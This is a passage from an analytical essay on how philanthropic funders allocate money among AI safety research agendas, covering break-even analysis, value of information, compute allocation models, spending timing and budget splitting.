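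The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants mainly for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that it recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations that year, with 86% going to AI. Each expert, or "recommender", draws a curve for every application that shows how valuable the next dollar would be at each level of funding, and the fund doesn't try to produce a single group opinion. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that recommenders adjust their curves as they discuss the applications. Alexander was one of the recommenders in that round. The funder also draws curves that show how much to defer to each recommender.

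An algorithm then allocates the money by cycling through the recommenders, directing some money on each turn according to one recommender's curves (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Suppose ten recommenders each control $1 million, seven value only A, and three prefer B for every dollar up to $3 million. A then gets $7 million and B gets $3 million, although B's average and median ratings are much lower than A's.

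According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* (2022), the process deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them are excited about. That makes sense if the best agendas look bad to most experts at first, but it also exposes the funder to the optimizer's curse. The funder can reduce this effect by deferring less to recommenders whose past favourites disappointed, though it takes years to identify them.

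The curves also have the advantage of measuring marginal value, whereas ratings from 1 to 5 don't show when a project has enough money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) used the recommenders' existing curves to work out where an additional $5 million or $15 million should go, without asking them to score everything again. The curves are still only opinions, and drawing one for each application takes more work than choosing a number from 1 to 5.

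A funder can't learn from any of these methods whether B's three supporters are right. The next step is to ask both sides which number in the causal chain they disagree about. If the supporters give B a 10% chance of producing a new result and the others give it 0.1%, they can discuss the evidence for that number. If they agree on the chance but disagree about how bad different outcomes would be, more evidence about B won't resolve the disagreement. A funder with a hundred projects can have experts score all of them, then build causal chains only for the few with the highest scores and for those, like B, that the experts disagree about most.

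## Finding the input value at which the choice would change

Supporters give B a 10% chance of a new result, and sceptics give it 0.1%. The funder can choose without a single agreed figure, as long as both sides agree whether the chance is above or below the value at which A and B are worth the same. Break-even analysis finds that value by holding the other inputs fixed, setting the two estimates of worth equal and solving for that chance.

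In the first, uncorrected estimates, A removes 0.5 basis points of risk per $10 million and B removes 2.4. (All the numbers for A and B are still hypothetical.) If *p* is B's chance of a new result, the two are equal when:

10% × 60% × *p* × 50% × 80% = 0.005%

This gives *p* = 0.21%, or about one in 480. B therefore keeps its lead unless the original 1% is almost five times too high. The same calculation works for the other inputs:

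| Input | Estimate | 90% range | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: chance of a new result | 1% | 0.03–4% | 0.21% |
| B: share of risk addressed | 60% | 42–82% | 12.5% |
| B: adoption | 50% | 32–73% | 10.4% |
| B: fraction of failure mode removed | 80% | 68–94% | 16.7% |
| A: chance of a new result | 5% | 2–10% | 24% |
| A: fraction of failure mode removed | 10% | 4–20% | 48% |
| Probability of catastrophe | 10% | 2.5–25% | None |

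Only B's chance of a new result has a break-even value inside its range. If that chance is lognormally distributed, the true figure has slightly more than a one in three chance of being below 0.21%. This makes it the input worth investigating, but it isn't a reason to reject B, because the average chance is still 1%.

Changing one input at a time can make a choice look safer than it is. If B's other three inputs were all at the bottom of their ranges, B's lead would fall from 4.8 times to about 1.8 times, and the break-even chance of a new result would rise from 0.21% to 0.55%. An analyst should therefore repeat the calculation with a pessimistic set of inputs.

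### Whether anyone can tell 1% from 0.2%

A track record would have to be very long to distinguish between the two values. Suppose a funder found 100 past projects as ambitious as B, and none had produced a new result. That would happen 37% of the time if each project had a 1% chance of success, and 82% of the time if each had a 0.2% chance, so the record would favour the lower figure by only about two to one. Several hundred comparable projects would be much more informative, but AI safety has no such record.

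Intuition is unlikely to do better, since Open Philanthropy's grantmakers were poor at telling likely events from unlikely ones even when about half the events happened. Someone who says "1%" may mean only that success is possible but unlikely, which is equally true of 0.2%.

A step in B's plan that is more likely to succeed than the whole plan is easier to study. Suppose the 1% comes from multiplying a 20% chance that B's central mathematical conjecture is true, a 10% chance that the researchers can then make it work on real AI systems, and a 50% chance that nobody else would have done so in time. If the other two chances stay fixed, the first would have to fall to about 4% for A to match B. Among 20 similar conjectures, a funder would expect four to be true at 20% and about one at 4%. Mathematicians may know of 20 such conjectures, and the researchers could test this one on small examples.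 Before the test, the supporters should say which result would bring their figure below the break-even value, and the sceptics should say which would bring theirs above it.

Correcting for noise makes other inputs more important. After shrinkage, B led A by 0.67 basis points to 0.50. B's raw estimate gets only a fifth of the weight, so its chance of a new result would still have to fall to about 0.22% for the two to be equal. However, they would also be equal if the prior had a standard deviation of 0.35 instead of 0.5, or if speculative agendas were typically worth about 70% as much as others, and nobody has the data to tell 70% from 100%. A funder who accepts the correction should treat the choice as close and look for evidence about B itself that would reduce the influence of the prior.

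### What better information is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. For A and B, the formula is:

value of information = Σ P(result) × max(value of A given result, value of B given result) − max(value of A now, value of B now)

To estimate the value of a study, the funder lists its possible results and works out which agenda would look better after each one. The study's value is the average value of those choices minus the value of the best choice available today. Before counting the study's cost, this difference can't be negative, because the funder can always ignore the study.

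Suppose a $500,000 pilot would test B's conjecture on small examples, and the funder starts from the corrected estimates of 0.50 and 0.67 basis points. There is a 20% chance of a promising result, which would raise B's estimate to 2.15, and an 80% chance of a disappointing one, which would lower it to 0.30. These average 0.67, as they must, since otherwise the funder should already have changed the estimate. After a promising result the funder would choose B, and after a disappointing one A:

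0.2 × 2.15 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.83 basis points

The information is worth 0.83 − 0.67 = 0.16 basis points. The pilot uses 5% of the $10 million, so if value is proportional to money, the remaining $9.5 million removes 0.95 × 0.83 = 0.79 basis points on average. That is 0.12 more than choosing B immediately would remove. The pilot would be worth buying for up to about $1.9 million.

The whole gain comes from the disappointing result, because after a promising one the funder makes the same choice they would have made anyway, although with more confidence.

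Waiting for a study's result can reduce the value of a grant by more than the study costs. If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, as the Center for AI Safety assumed, a pilot that held up the whole grant for a year would reduce 0.79 to 0.63, and the funder would do better to choose B today. At that rate, the pilot has to finish within about nine months to be worthwhile.

### Large uncertainties that don't matter

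The probability of catastrophe cancels when we compare A and B, so learning whether it is 2.5% or 25% would not help with this choice, though it may matter for other choices.

An uncertainty that affects only one agenda can be equally irrelevant. Suppose the funder trusts the uncorrected estimates, and a pilot has a 20% chance of raising B's estimate from 2.4 to 8.4 and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.9. B would beat A's 0.5 after either result, even though the two results differ more than ninefold, so the funder should not pay for the pilot.

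Even perfect knowledge of every input would be worth fairly little to this funder. With the ranges in the table, always choosing the better agenda would raise the average result from 2.4 basis points to about 2.55, which is worth about $600,000 of a $10 million grant. A is better in a third of the simulated runs, but the funder loses little by choosing B in those runs because A's value is usually modest. No study can be worth more than perfect knowledge, so a funder can do this calculation before paying for one.

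### Where extra safety compute should come from

AI companies face a similar choice when they divide their computing power. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that governments could require companies to use minimum shares of it for outside customers and for safety research, leaving the rest for capability research, which makes models more powerful. If safety research gets more, customers or capability research must get less. Gan (2026) built a model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* to find out which of the two should get less.

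The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, or probability per month if it hasn't happened yet, is:

hazard = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

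State risk builds up for as long as a dangerous model is in use. Step risk comes from each advance in capability, however long the advance takes. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers all later hazard, and adding 0.69 to the stock halves that hazard. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard summed over the whole period.

A regulator tries to make that probability as low as possible without taking too much from customers. In the main case, the regulator can reduce the value of the services customers receive during the takeoff period by at most 11.5%, and can delay any advance in capability by at most 12 months. If all the extra safety research comes out of customers' share at a constant rate, the 11.5% cap allows safety's share to rise from 5% to 14.8%, which reduces customers' share to 35.2%.

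Gan then asks where one more percentage point for safety should come from. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get now but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each advance but also exposes people to each dangerous model for longer. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up once capability reaches its endpoint.

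| Source of the next percentage point | Hazard removed | Services lost (index units) | Hazard removed per unit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Capability research is the better source of compute for safety research if customers can use none of the freed compute, and customers are the better source if they can use all of it, so the break-even value lies in between. A point taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than a point taken from customers. It is therefore worth taking as long as customers lose less than 0.49 units, which is 25% more than they lose when the point is taken from them directly. Their loss reaches 0.49 when they receive 63.5% of compute after the frontier is finished.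 The compute for extra safety research should come from customers alone above that share, and from capability research as well below it.

The threshold depends on the share of compute that capability research uses before the frontier is finished. When that share is larger, losing one percentage point of compute reduces it by a smaller fraction and causes less delay. Once capability research uses more than about 64% of compute, the threshold rises above 95%, the most that customers could receive in the main case. Capability research should then give up the point, no matter how much compute customers can use.

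Companies could measure this second figure. Gan calculates from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its stock-market listing, that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Based on those accounts, extra safety compute should come from capability research.

But the 73% also includes free users, internal use and safety research. Safety took about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026, which would be roughly four of the 73 points. If free users and internal use accounted for another five points or so, capability research would be back at 64%. Gan also cites an estimate that research and development made up only about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. The accounts point towards capability research, but a more detailed breakdown would be valuable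 because it could change the answer.

### What Gan's model establishes and what it assumes

The model assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the calculation provides no evidence for that figure. In the main case, safety research paid for by customers and concentrated early in the takeoff period cuts the probability from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, the same research cuts it to 14%. The threshold is 63.5% in both cases, and also at starting probabilities of 10% and 5%. People who disagree widely about the danger can therefore use the same funding rule, provided they accept the rest of the model.

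The rest includes several untested assumptions. Gan chose the hazard functions, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75% to 40%. At a tenth of that productivity, the threshold falls to 38%, and customers should pay even if they can use none of the freed compute. The model also covers only one company, whose rivals don't react to what it does.

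Gan's most fragile assumption may be that the value of customer services grows with the square root of the amount supplied, so each further cut hurts customers more than the last. If value grew with the fourth root, the threshold would be 240%, and the compute should always come from capability research. If it grew with the three-quarter power, the threshold would be 43%. Gan calls the square root a choice about how to value services, not an estimate. Existing studies of demand for AI services imply that the value of extra services falls even faster than it would with the fourth root, which favours taking compute from capability research, though these studies measure only short-run demand.

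Gan proves that, if the model's equations hold, a break-even share exists and depends on how costly delay is, how much extra safety research achieves and how customers value services. Raising the cap on lost services eventually makes capability research the cheaper source, as long as slowing it still removes a reasonable amount of hazard. In the main calibration, this happens when the cap rises from 11.5% to about 30%. The 63.5% figure is specific to that calibration, so a regulator shouldn't write it into a rule.

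Gan also suggests that regulators should first study whether safety research speeds up capabilities. The regulator must choose a fixed division of compute without knowing which of 13 descriptions of safety research is correct. In the ten where safety research does not speed up capabilities, the chosen division leaves the probability of catastrophe at most 0.15 percentage points higher than an informed choice would. Where it does, the gap can reach 5.9 points if customers can use all the freed compute. Learning whether this spillover exists would eliminate the gap, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave it at 5.9. The comparison covers only constant divisions from a fixed list and assumes that the information is free and perfect.

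### Paying people to change a probability

The probability of catastrophe matters much more to a funder deciding how much to spend on AI safety at all. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published some of the probabilities behind its AI grants and offered to pay people who changed them. Beckstead, in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, described prizes from $15,000 to $1.5 million. The largest were for changes to three probabilities about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any job a person can do at low cost:

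| Claim | Stated probability | $500,000 prize | $1.5 million prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, losing control of it will cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

Beckstead stated his own probabilities and described them as fair betting odds. He thought better answers could change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The fund reserved its largest prizes for large changes because these would be easier to recognise and have clearer consequences for its work. Since entrants might doubt that the fund would admit a mistake, a separate panel of superforecasters could recommend prizes that the fund had refused.

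This is close to paying for information only when it changes a decision. If a winning essay redirected $200 million, the money would have to do only 0.25% more good in its new use to cover a $500,000 prize. But the thresholds are less useful than break-even values would be, because Beckstead didn't say which grants the fund would start or stop making at 7% or 35%.

The fund never found out how well the big prizes worked, because FTX filed for bankruptcy during the contest and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, said anyone was now very unlikely to be paid, and suggested that entrants submit their work to a contest Open Philanthropy was planning for 2023. That contest's first prizes were $50,000 each, and one went to *AGI and the EMH*, in which Basil Halperin and colleagues argued that financial markets did not expect AGI within 30 years. Open Philanthropy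 also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its forecasting tournament, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

### When to spend the money

The date of AGI also affects how quickly a funder should spend. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence together determine how prepared people are when AGI arrives. The chance of a good outcome rises slowly with preparedness at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

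The best average spending rates for 2022–2030, as a percentage of the funder's capital each year, were approximately:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

(Other passages in the essay put the last figure at 6.5% or 9%.) Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year, and the best spending rate was much higher under nearly every version of the model. A harder problem calls for more immediate spending in the first column, where little time is left, but less in the last column, where the funder has time to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

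The estimates are now mainly of historical interest. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reported thinking about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. The starting capital of $4 billion came from an estimate of effective altruism's total wealth, more than half of which belonged to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX collapsed within weeks. In the model, a funder with half the money achieves about 69% as much.

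In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) then used the model to estimate the value of information about the date of AGI. He compared two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder who went from being nearly certain of the later forecast to nearly certain of the earlier one, and changed their spending schedule to match, would improve their chance of success by about 40%. The opposite change would improve it by about 20%. But moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the earlier forecast brought very little benefit, because the best schedules at those two confidence levels were so similar. By these estimates, funders should pay for timelines research if it could overturn a confident view, but not if it would only refine an uncertain one.

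Shorter timelines change several of the model's inputs. A median AGI date of 2030 was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote and is four years away now, so even their first column assumes more time than a funder with that median has. Research and influence also have less time to lose value. Cook and Corlouer assumed that research loses about 3% of its value each year and that influence loses half of its value every 2.8 years. Influence would keep about 37% of its value over four years, compared with less than 1% over twenty, so early spending on it looks much less wasteful when AGI is close.

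Saving also earns less over a shorter period. They expected investments to return 8.5% a year in the long run, which turns $1 into $1.28 after three years and $3.40 after fifteen. If a dollar will buy the same amount of research in three years as it does today, saving it until then is better only if there is at least a 78% chance that AGI will take more than three years (1 ÷ 1.28 = 0.78). A funder whose median forecast for AGI is three years away gives this a 50% chance and should spend the dollar now.

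Cheaper research could reverse that conclusion. Cook and Corlouer treated safety research and AI capabilities as independent, but AI agents can now do some safety research at a small fraction of the human cost. For the funder with a three-year median, saving breaks even if a dollar will buy about 57% more research in three years than it does today (0.5 × 1.28 × 1.57 ≈ 1). For work with measurable results, like A's, agents could plausibly bring a much larger gain, which favours postponing the parts nobody needs soon. It is less clear that they will do the same for B's search for new ideas, and B's researchers may also need the three years.

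## Splitting a budget instead of picking a winner

So far we have assumed that the whole $10 million goes to either A or B. A funder can usually split it, and the loss from a wrong estimate then depends on how fast returns diminish, meaning how much less each extra dollar achieves than the one before.

When returns are constant, the whole budget should go to the option with the higher return. If we assume that B produces 2.4 basis points per $10 million and A produces 0.5, every dollar moved from A to B raises the total. A funder who gave everything to A instead would lose 79% of the achievable value.

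### Shares in proportion to value

Returns are logarithmic when each doubling of spending adds the same amount of value. Suppose agenda *i* gets xᵢ dollars and produces aᵢ ln(xᵢ) units of value, where aᵢ measures how good the agenda is. The funder wants to maximize total value with a budget of X dollars.

An extra dollar for agenda *i* adds aᵢ/xᵢ. If this figure were higher for one agenda than for another, moving a dollar to the first would raise the total. In the best split it therefore has the same value, λ, for every agenda:

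aᵢ / xᵢ = λ, so xᵢ = aᵢ / λ

The amounts must add up to X, which means that λ = (a₁ + a₂ + …) / X, and so:

xᵢ = X × aᵢ / (a₁ + a₂ + …)

Each agenda gets a share of the budget proportional to its aᵢ. The rule requires marginal returns at equal spending, but the earlier estimates for A and B were for the next $10 million on top of each agenda's existing funding. If we assume that the marginal returns at equal spending are 2.4 for B and 0.5 for A, B gets 83% of the budget (2.4 / 2.9) and A gets 17%.

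The same model gives the cost of a wrong split. If pᵢ are the best shares and sᵢ the actual ones, the wasted fraction of the budget is:

1 − (s₁/p₁)^p₁ × (s₂/p₂)^p₂ × …

An even split wastes 21%, because a funder who divided the money 83 to 17 could do as much good with $7.9 million as the even split does with $10 million. Here are the losses from other beliefs, if B really is 4.8 times as good as A:

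| Funder's belief | Split (B to A) | Budget wasted |
|---|---|---|
| B is 9.6 times as good | 91 to 9 | 3% |
| B is 4.8 times as good | 83 to 17 | 0% |
| B is 2.4 times as good | 71 to 29 | 4% |
| B is 1.35 times as good (the corrected estimates) | 57 to 43 | 14% |
| They are equally good | 50 to 50 | 21% |
| A is 4.8 times as good | 17 to 83 | 64% |

An error of a factor of two in either direction hardly matters. Even taking the wrong side in the dispute over shrinkage wastes at most about a sixth of the budget. If the corrected estimates are right, an 83 to 17 split wastes 16% and an even split only 1%. But a funder who gets the order badly wrong still loses most of the money's value, so funders who use the rule still need estimates.

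Precise estimates matter most when the funder can't divide the money, or when returns barely diminish over the amount at stake. Examples are a single large computing cluster, a new institute that has to choose one programme, and a researcher's choice of career.

### How fast returns diminish in research

Returns may diminish more slowly than a logarithm implies. Karnofsky guessed in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that, for a funder already giving tens of millions of dollars a year to a cause such as AI risk, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. If marginal returns to spending x are proportional to 1/x^γ, the best shares are proportional to aᵢ^(1/γ). A γ of 1 gives the logarithmic rule, and Karnofsky's guess corresponds to a γ of about 0.7. As γ approaches zero, the share for the agenda with the highest aᵢ approaches the whole budget.

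| Effect of ten times the money | Best share for B | Wasted by an even split | Wasted by giving B everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the value (constant returns) | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| 3.2 times the value (square root) | 96% | 30% | 4% |
| 2 times the value (Karnofsky's guess) | 90% | 26% | 21% |
| A fixed addition (logarithmic) | 83% | 21% | Undefined |

The last entry is undefined because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. No real agenda is infinitely bad without funding, so the logarithmic rule can only hold over a limited range.

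We have theoretical reasons to expect roughly logarithmic returns from research spending. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt considers a field with many separate problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and is mostly unrelated to their benefits. If about as many problems cost $10–100 million as cost $1–10 million, solving the harder group costs ten times as much but provides roughly the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore produces roughly the same amount of progress.

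He tested the approximation on a spreadsheet of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, with researchers working on all of them at once. If returns were logarithmic, doubling spending from 1,000 to 2,000 units would halve the marginal value. In the spreadsheet, it fell by a factor of only 1.4, or 1.9 with 200 problems, which covered a wider range of difficulty. The approximation is least accurate when work in a field is just beginning or nearly finished, and it fails if one discovery is worth much more than all the others.

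A's many small improvements suit these assumptions better than B's single conjecture. But Cotton-Barratt had argued in an earlier essay that when nobody knows how hard a single problem is, the expected returns on it are often roughly logarithmic too. A funder who can't tell whether B needs $3 million or $300 million might reasonably think that each doubling of spending adds about the same chance of success. B would still either succeed or fail, but its expected value would rise smoothly with spending.

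*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that few problems people bother to analyse are ten times less tractable than a typical one. If one doubling of resources gives a typical problem a 10% chance of being solved, a problem ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance. If the essay is right, a claim that one agenda is thousands of times as good as another usually has to rest on the better agenda's importance or on how little money it gets.

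### The record of equal splits in finance

Investors have compared simple splits with sophisticated optimisation for decades, using far better data than research funders have. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested 14 portfolio-selection models against a rule that divides money equally among the available assets. They used seven sets of market data and judged each model on returns that had not been used to fit it. No model was consistently better than the equal split on return relative to risk, the value of the returns to a cautious investor, or the amount of trading required.

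The 2006 draft *1/N* shows how optimisation can turn a small estimation error into an extreme portfolio. In its example, two assets each have a true expected return of 8% and move almost perfectly together, so the best portfolio is half of each. If an analyst estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the standard formula puts 635% of the investor's money into it and −535% into the second, which is a large bet against the second asset.

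With enough data, the standard model would eventually beat an equal split. By the draft's calculations, using figures typical of the US stock market, that would take more than 3,000 months of data for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50. Analysts normally use 60 or 120. Models with statistical corrections for estimation error, including shrinkage, still did much worse than models that simply prohibited bets against an asset. This gives some support for setting a simple limit on how much an uncertain estimate can change the allocation.

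Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023. No strategy beat the equal split in every dataset, though more strategies beat it in some datasets than in the original study. On a set of US industries, the standard model's ratio of return to risk would have been 0.55 with hindsight but was 0.06 in practice, compared with 0.22 for the equal split. On another set, with 24 assets, the model's ratio was 0.42 and the equal split's was 0.19. Other researchers have proposed strategies that they say do better.

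DeMiguel and colleagues used the equal split as a benchmark and did not recommend it as a strategy. There are also several reasons why their result may not carry over to research:

- Investors bid up the price of a promising share until it is no longer a bargain. Nothing similar evens out research agendas, so one could easily be ten times as good as another. The draft found that optimisation works best when the optimal portfolio is much better than the equal one and there are few assets, and a choice between A and B may meet both conditions.
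- A funder can't give A minus $53 million, so the most extreme mistakes in finance are impossible.
- Investors spread their money mainly to reduce risk, whereas the split between A and B came entirely from diminishing returns.
- An equal split depends on how the funder draws up the list. If B's researchers divided their work into two proposals, B's share would rise from half to two thirds.

But funders have little data. An investor with ten years of monthly returns knows much more about each asset than a funder knows about B, so a complicated formula is even less likely to work for dividing money among agendas than for dividing it among investments. An equal split is a useful benchmark here too, and a funder who departs from it should be able to say which estimate justifies doing so.

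### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy spread its money across causes for a different reason. It found several "worldviews" plausible, meaning sets of beliefs that each favour one kind of giving, and evidence may never settle which is right. It therefore divided its resources among them, an approach it called worldview diversification.

Karnofsky's example compared helping people with helping chickens. GiveWell estimated that a malaria charity could prevent the loss of a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages spared more than 200 hens per dollar, or roughly one year of hen life for every cent. The campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, and no good if hens don't matter at all.

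Averaging over the two views gives an answer that depends on the unit of value, and nobody has a neutral way to choose the unit. Open Philanthropy explained in 2018 that if the analyst measures everything in human lives, even a 10% chance that a chicken counts for 1% of a person would send most of the money to chickens. If the analyst uses chicken lives instead, a small chance that a person is worth an astronomical number of chickens would send it all to people.

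Diminishing returns provide a more practical argument for splitting the budget. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others, and ten times the money does twice the good. Giving the whole budget to the best one yields 2 × 5 = 10 units of good. Splitting it evenly yields 5 + 9 = 14. Karnofsky accepted that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

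He also imagined people with different values making an agreement before they knew which of them would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would fund some of the others' priorities. Based on his estimate of diminishing returns, the rich person would lose at most about half of what they could have achieved, and the others would gain far more.

Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own funding bar. In 2018 it expected at least half to go to buckets focused on the long-term future and about 10% to straightforward charity, mainly GiveWell's recommendations. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Coefficient Giving has no precise formula for dividing money among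 them, and it accepts that the result won't maximise impact by any single standard. It still spends heavily on more than one worldview. In July 2026, for example, it announced $1 billion for GiveWell (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*).

Most of this argument concerns how much AI safety should get compared with other causes. It has little bearing on the choice between A and B, because both reduce the chance of the same catastrophe. It applies more closely when funders disagree about methods. A funder who finds it equally reasonable to trust the causal chain and to trust the record of similar agendas could give each approach its own budget, but would still have to use judgement to set the size of each.

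### Timelines and learning

Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive can also justify a split. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, A's work is worth 1.0 basis points only if AI arrives early, and B's is worth 4.8 only if it arrives late. The averages are again 0.5 for A and 2.4 for B. With constant returns, the funder would give everything to B and have nothing useful if AI came early. With logarithmic returns, A would still get 17% of the budget, which hedges against early arrival. If the chance of early arrival rose to 80%, the averages would be 0.8 for A and 0.96 for B, and the best split would be about 45% to A and 55% to B.

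*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues for tilting the budget further towards risks that may come early. If AI arrives late, many more people will probably have joined the field by then, so today's money will make less difference. That favours A, unless B's work takes so long that newcomers couldn't finish it in time.

Funding several agendas can also teach a funder which ones deserve more, even without a formal pilot study. Open Philanthropy wanted staff and contacts in many causes so that it could expand any of them quickly if its views changed. Karnofsky added that a funder that makes several long-shot bets can assess its own judgement better than one that makes a single bet. If a funder makes ten bets that each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. For ten agendas like B, each with a 1% chance, that falls to about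 10%, so their funders have to learn from intermediate results instead.

### Aversion to risk and ambiguity

Everything above assumes a risk-neutral funder. In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a donor who dislikes risk or acting on unknown probabilities (ambiguity) can have good reason to split donations even if one charity looks most promising.

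A funder who is averse to bad outcomes for the world will value preventing a catastrophe more, but by the same proportion for A and B, so B keeps its lead. A funder may instead be averse to making no difference, or to making matters worse. The chance that A's money yields a new result that developers adopt is 5% × 50% = 2.5%, compared with 0.5% for B, so a funder who mainly wants to have achieved something should prefer A.

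Rethink Priorities first studied how much such attitudes matter in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, which considers a choice between a nearly certain small benefit and a 1% chance of a large one. Its researchers later modelled twelve hypothetical projects that each spend $100 million to reduce existential risk, all with positive expected value. Some projects had a 45% chance of increasing the risk if they had any effect, and these became worse than doing nothing once the funder was even slightly averse to making things worse. Those with only a 10% chance of backfiring stayed better than doing nothing under a small to moderate amount of this aversion. When the funder was instead averse to bad outcomes for the world, reducing existential risk became more attractive relative to other causes.

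The possibility of harm therefore matters more to a funder averse to making things worse than to a risk-neutral one. But *Better difference-making views* objects that almost every intervention can backfire, including through unforeseeable side effects. A funder who gives extra weight to every such risk may end up doing nothing, and it is hard to see why the beneficiaries should prefer that.

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations using an explicit model of these questions. Its options include GiveWell's fund, several animal welfare funds and Longview Philanthropy's fund for AI safety. The model scores each option under several worldviews, which can differ in moral weights, attitudes to risk and how much they value the future. It then allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score after each step to reflect diminishing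 returns. The model combines the worldviews using nine methods, and the final split is a weighted average of the results.

The repeated steps compute what the derivation for A and B found with algebra, because each step puts money where the next dollar looks most valuable. How quickly returns diminish can also largely determine the result. Under an optimistic view of animal welfare, an earlier Rethink Priorities tool allocated almost no money to it when returns fell quickly and the whole budget when they fell slowly.

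A commenter worried that many of the fund's researchers had advocated for animal welfare, and that this could influence the many subjective choices in the model. Rethink Priorities replied that the project's leader had started in global health, and that it had published its assumptions so that critics could challenge specific inputs. Publishing them helps, but a reader who disagrees with the choice of nine methods can't fix that by changing a moral weight. The fund has since made its first round of grants, described in Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*.

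### When to concentrate

A committee that can't choose between A and B may give each half the budget so that nobody loses the argument, then call the result diversification. *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas* makes a similar complaint about Open Philanthropy, whose figures implied that cage-free campaigns were about a thousand times as cost-effective as a criminal justice project. With logarithmic returns, spending on the campaigns relative to the project would have to grow a thousandfold before the two were equally good at the margin. Diminishing returns alone could not justify funding both, so the funder would have to doubt the estimates or appeal to a difference in values. Anyone proposing a split should say which of these reasons it depends on.

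Some agendas also need a minimum amount of money. Suppose B's researchers can't assemble a useful team for less than $6 million. An even split of $10 million would give them $5 million, which is too little, while the 83 to 17 split would give them $8.3 million. With a budget of $7 million, B's 83% would be only $5.8 million. The funder would then have to raise B's share, find a co-funder or give everything to A. The choice is again close to winner-take-all, and the accuracy of B's estimate matters as much as it did at the start.

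A small donor should usually give to one agenda. Karnofsky did not think worldview diversification made sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, and Coefficient Giving also says smaller donors can reasonably focus on a single area. Such a donor barely changes the marginal returns of anything they fund, so the diversification that matters is the whole field's. To judge it, a donor would need to know what all the other funders of AI safety support. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* mentions Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Astralis and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund among these funders.

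The logarithmic rule then applies to everyone's money combined. If B is 4.8 times as good as A at equal spending, the next dollar does more good in B only while B receives less than 4.8 times as much as A. Suppose other funders already give B $95 million and A $5 million. A donor with $10 million should give all of it to A, even if convinced that B is the better agenda, because B would still receive more than six times as much as A.

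## Funding decisions in which numbers were used, ignored or missing

Funders publish few of their estimates and rarely explain how much an estimate influenced them. But for six decisions between 2009 and 2026, the public record is good enough to compare the available numbers with what people did.

### Eight lives per dollar

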